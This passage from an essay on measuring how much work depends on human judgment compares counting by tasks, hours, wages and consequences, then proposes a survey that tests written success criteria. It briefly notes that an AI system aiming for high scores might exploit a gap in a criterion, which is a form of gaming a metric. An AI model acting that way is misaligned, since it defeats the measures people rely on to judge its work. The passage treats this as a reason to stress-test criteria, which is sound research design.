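Later passenger counts will show whether the forecast was right, but somebody has to decide whether to rely on it before then. A program can grade networks once the council has set the weights. The notices need a reader at every stage. And for all five tasks, a person decides that the work is worth doing. The share of the office's work that involves human judgment is then:

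| Place where judgment enters | By tasks | By hours | By wages | By consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing the criterion | 40% | 20% | 32% | 60% |
| Grading each output | 20% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Accepting the result | 60% | 35% | 50% | 75% |

Estimates of how much useful work depends on human judgment can truthfully be as low as 5 percent or as high as 100 percent, depending on what is counted. The relevant row here is the criterion for success, where the range is still 20 to 60 percent.

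The count by tasks is the least reliable because it depends on how the list is divided. If the office listed weekday and weekend timetables separately, the criterion row would fall from 40 to 33 percent, though the work would be the same. Hours better measure how much labour is involved, but they include all the time spent on any task that involves judgment. The planner who recommends a network may spend seven hours on calculations and one on the decision. Automation also changes the share of hours. If software took over the passenger counts and timetable checks, tasks without an independent criterion would rise from 20 to 57 percent of the hours people work.

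Counting work by wages gives more weight to senior staff, whose decisions may matter more, but pay is a poor measure of importance. Counting it by consequences comes closest to what most people would want to know, but consequences are the hardest to measure. For example, when a bus route is cut, measuring the harm in passenger-hours leaves out residents who stop travelling as a result, so someone has to make a judgment about the network before recording the harm.

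The method of counting affects results from real data too. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index, the average occupation scores 29.0. When they weight occupations by the number of positions in a large database of online professional profiles, every level of seniority scores above 34. Some of the difference may be because office workers are more likely than stonemasons to have such profiles.

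### A survey that could give an estimate

A cheap first step would be to ask workers to rescore a few hundred of the index's tasks on verification alone, with no credit for rubrics or AI graders. The task scores are public, so researchers could see at once how far the workers' answers differ from the model's. But people may wrongly think that a task has a clear criterion, or that it has none, so a usable estimate would require them to try writing one:

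1. Researchers draw 400 tasks from workers' time diaries, physical work included, so that a task's chance of selection depends on how many hours people spend on it. They also record pay and who would suffer from a mistake.
2. For each task, they ask the worker and whoever receives the work how people choose the goal, grade the result and decide to use it, and how long each of these takes.
3. A team spends a week writing a criterion that doesn't refer to anyone's verdict.
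4. The team tests the criterion as it would a rubric, by having people who normally judge such work compare unlabelled outputs with equal scores. Some outputs come from workers and, where possible, others come from an AI system that aims for high scores. If the judges share a preference, the team revises the criterion and tries again, up to three times.

The judges should include people with different interests, such as householders and conservationists in a dispute over a road. If the members of each group agree but the groups disagree, the criterion is contested, and the researchers should report such tasks separately. They should do the same for tasks whose criterion works but takes years to measure.

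With a sample of 400 tasks, an estimate that about 50 percent of work hours depend on human judgment would have a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin would be wider if tasks were weighted by wages or consequences, because a few well-paid or dangerous tasks would make up much of the total. If three judges each made 20 comparisons per task, and each comparison took an hour, one round would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. A pilot with 100 tasks would take a quarter of the time and have a margin of about 10 points.

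The survey's result could be wrong in either direction. A better team might find a criterion where the first team found none, and a stronger AI system might exploit a gap in a criterion that had passed. Researchers could repeat the survey every few years with the same tasks, new teams and newer systems. Tasks for which no criterion ever passed would be the most likely to depend on human judgment.
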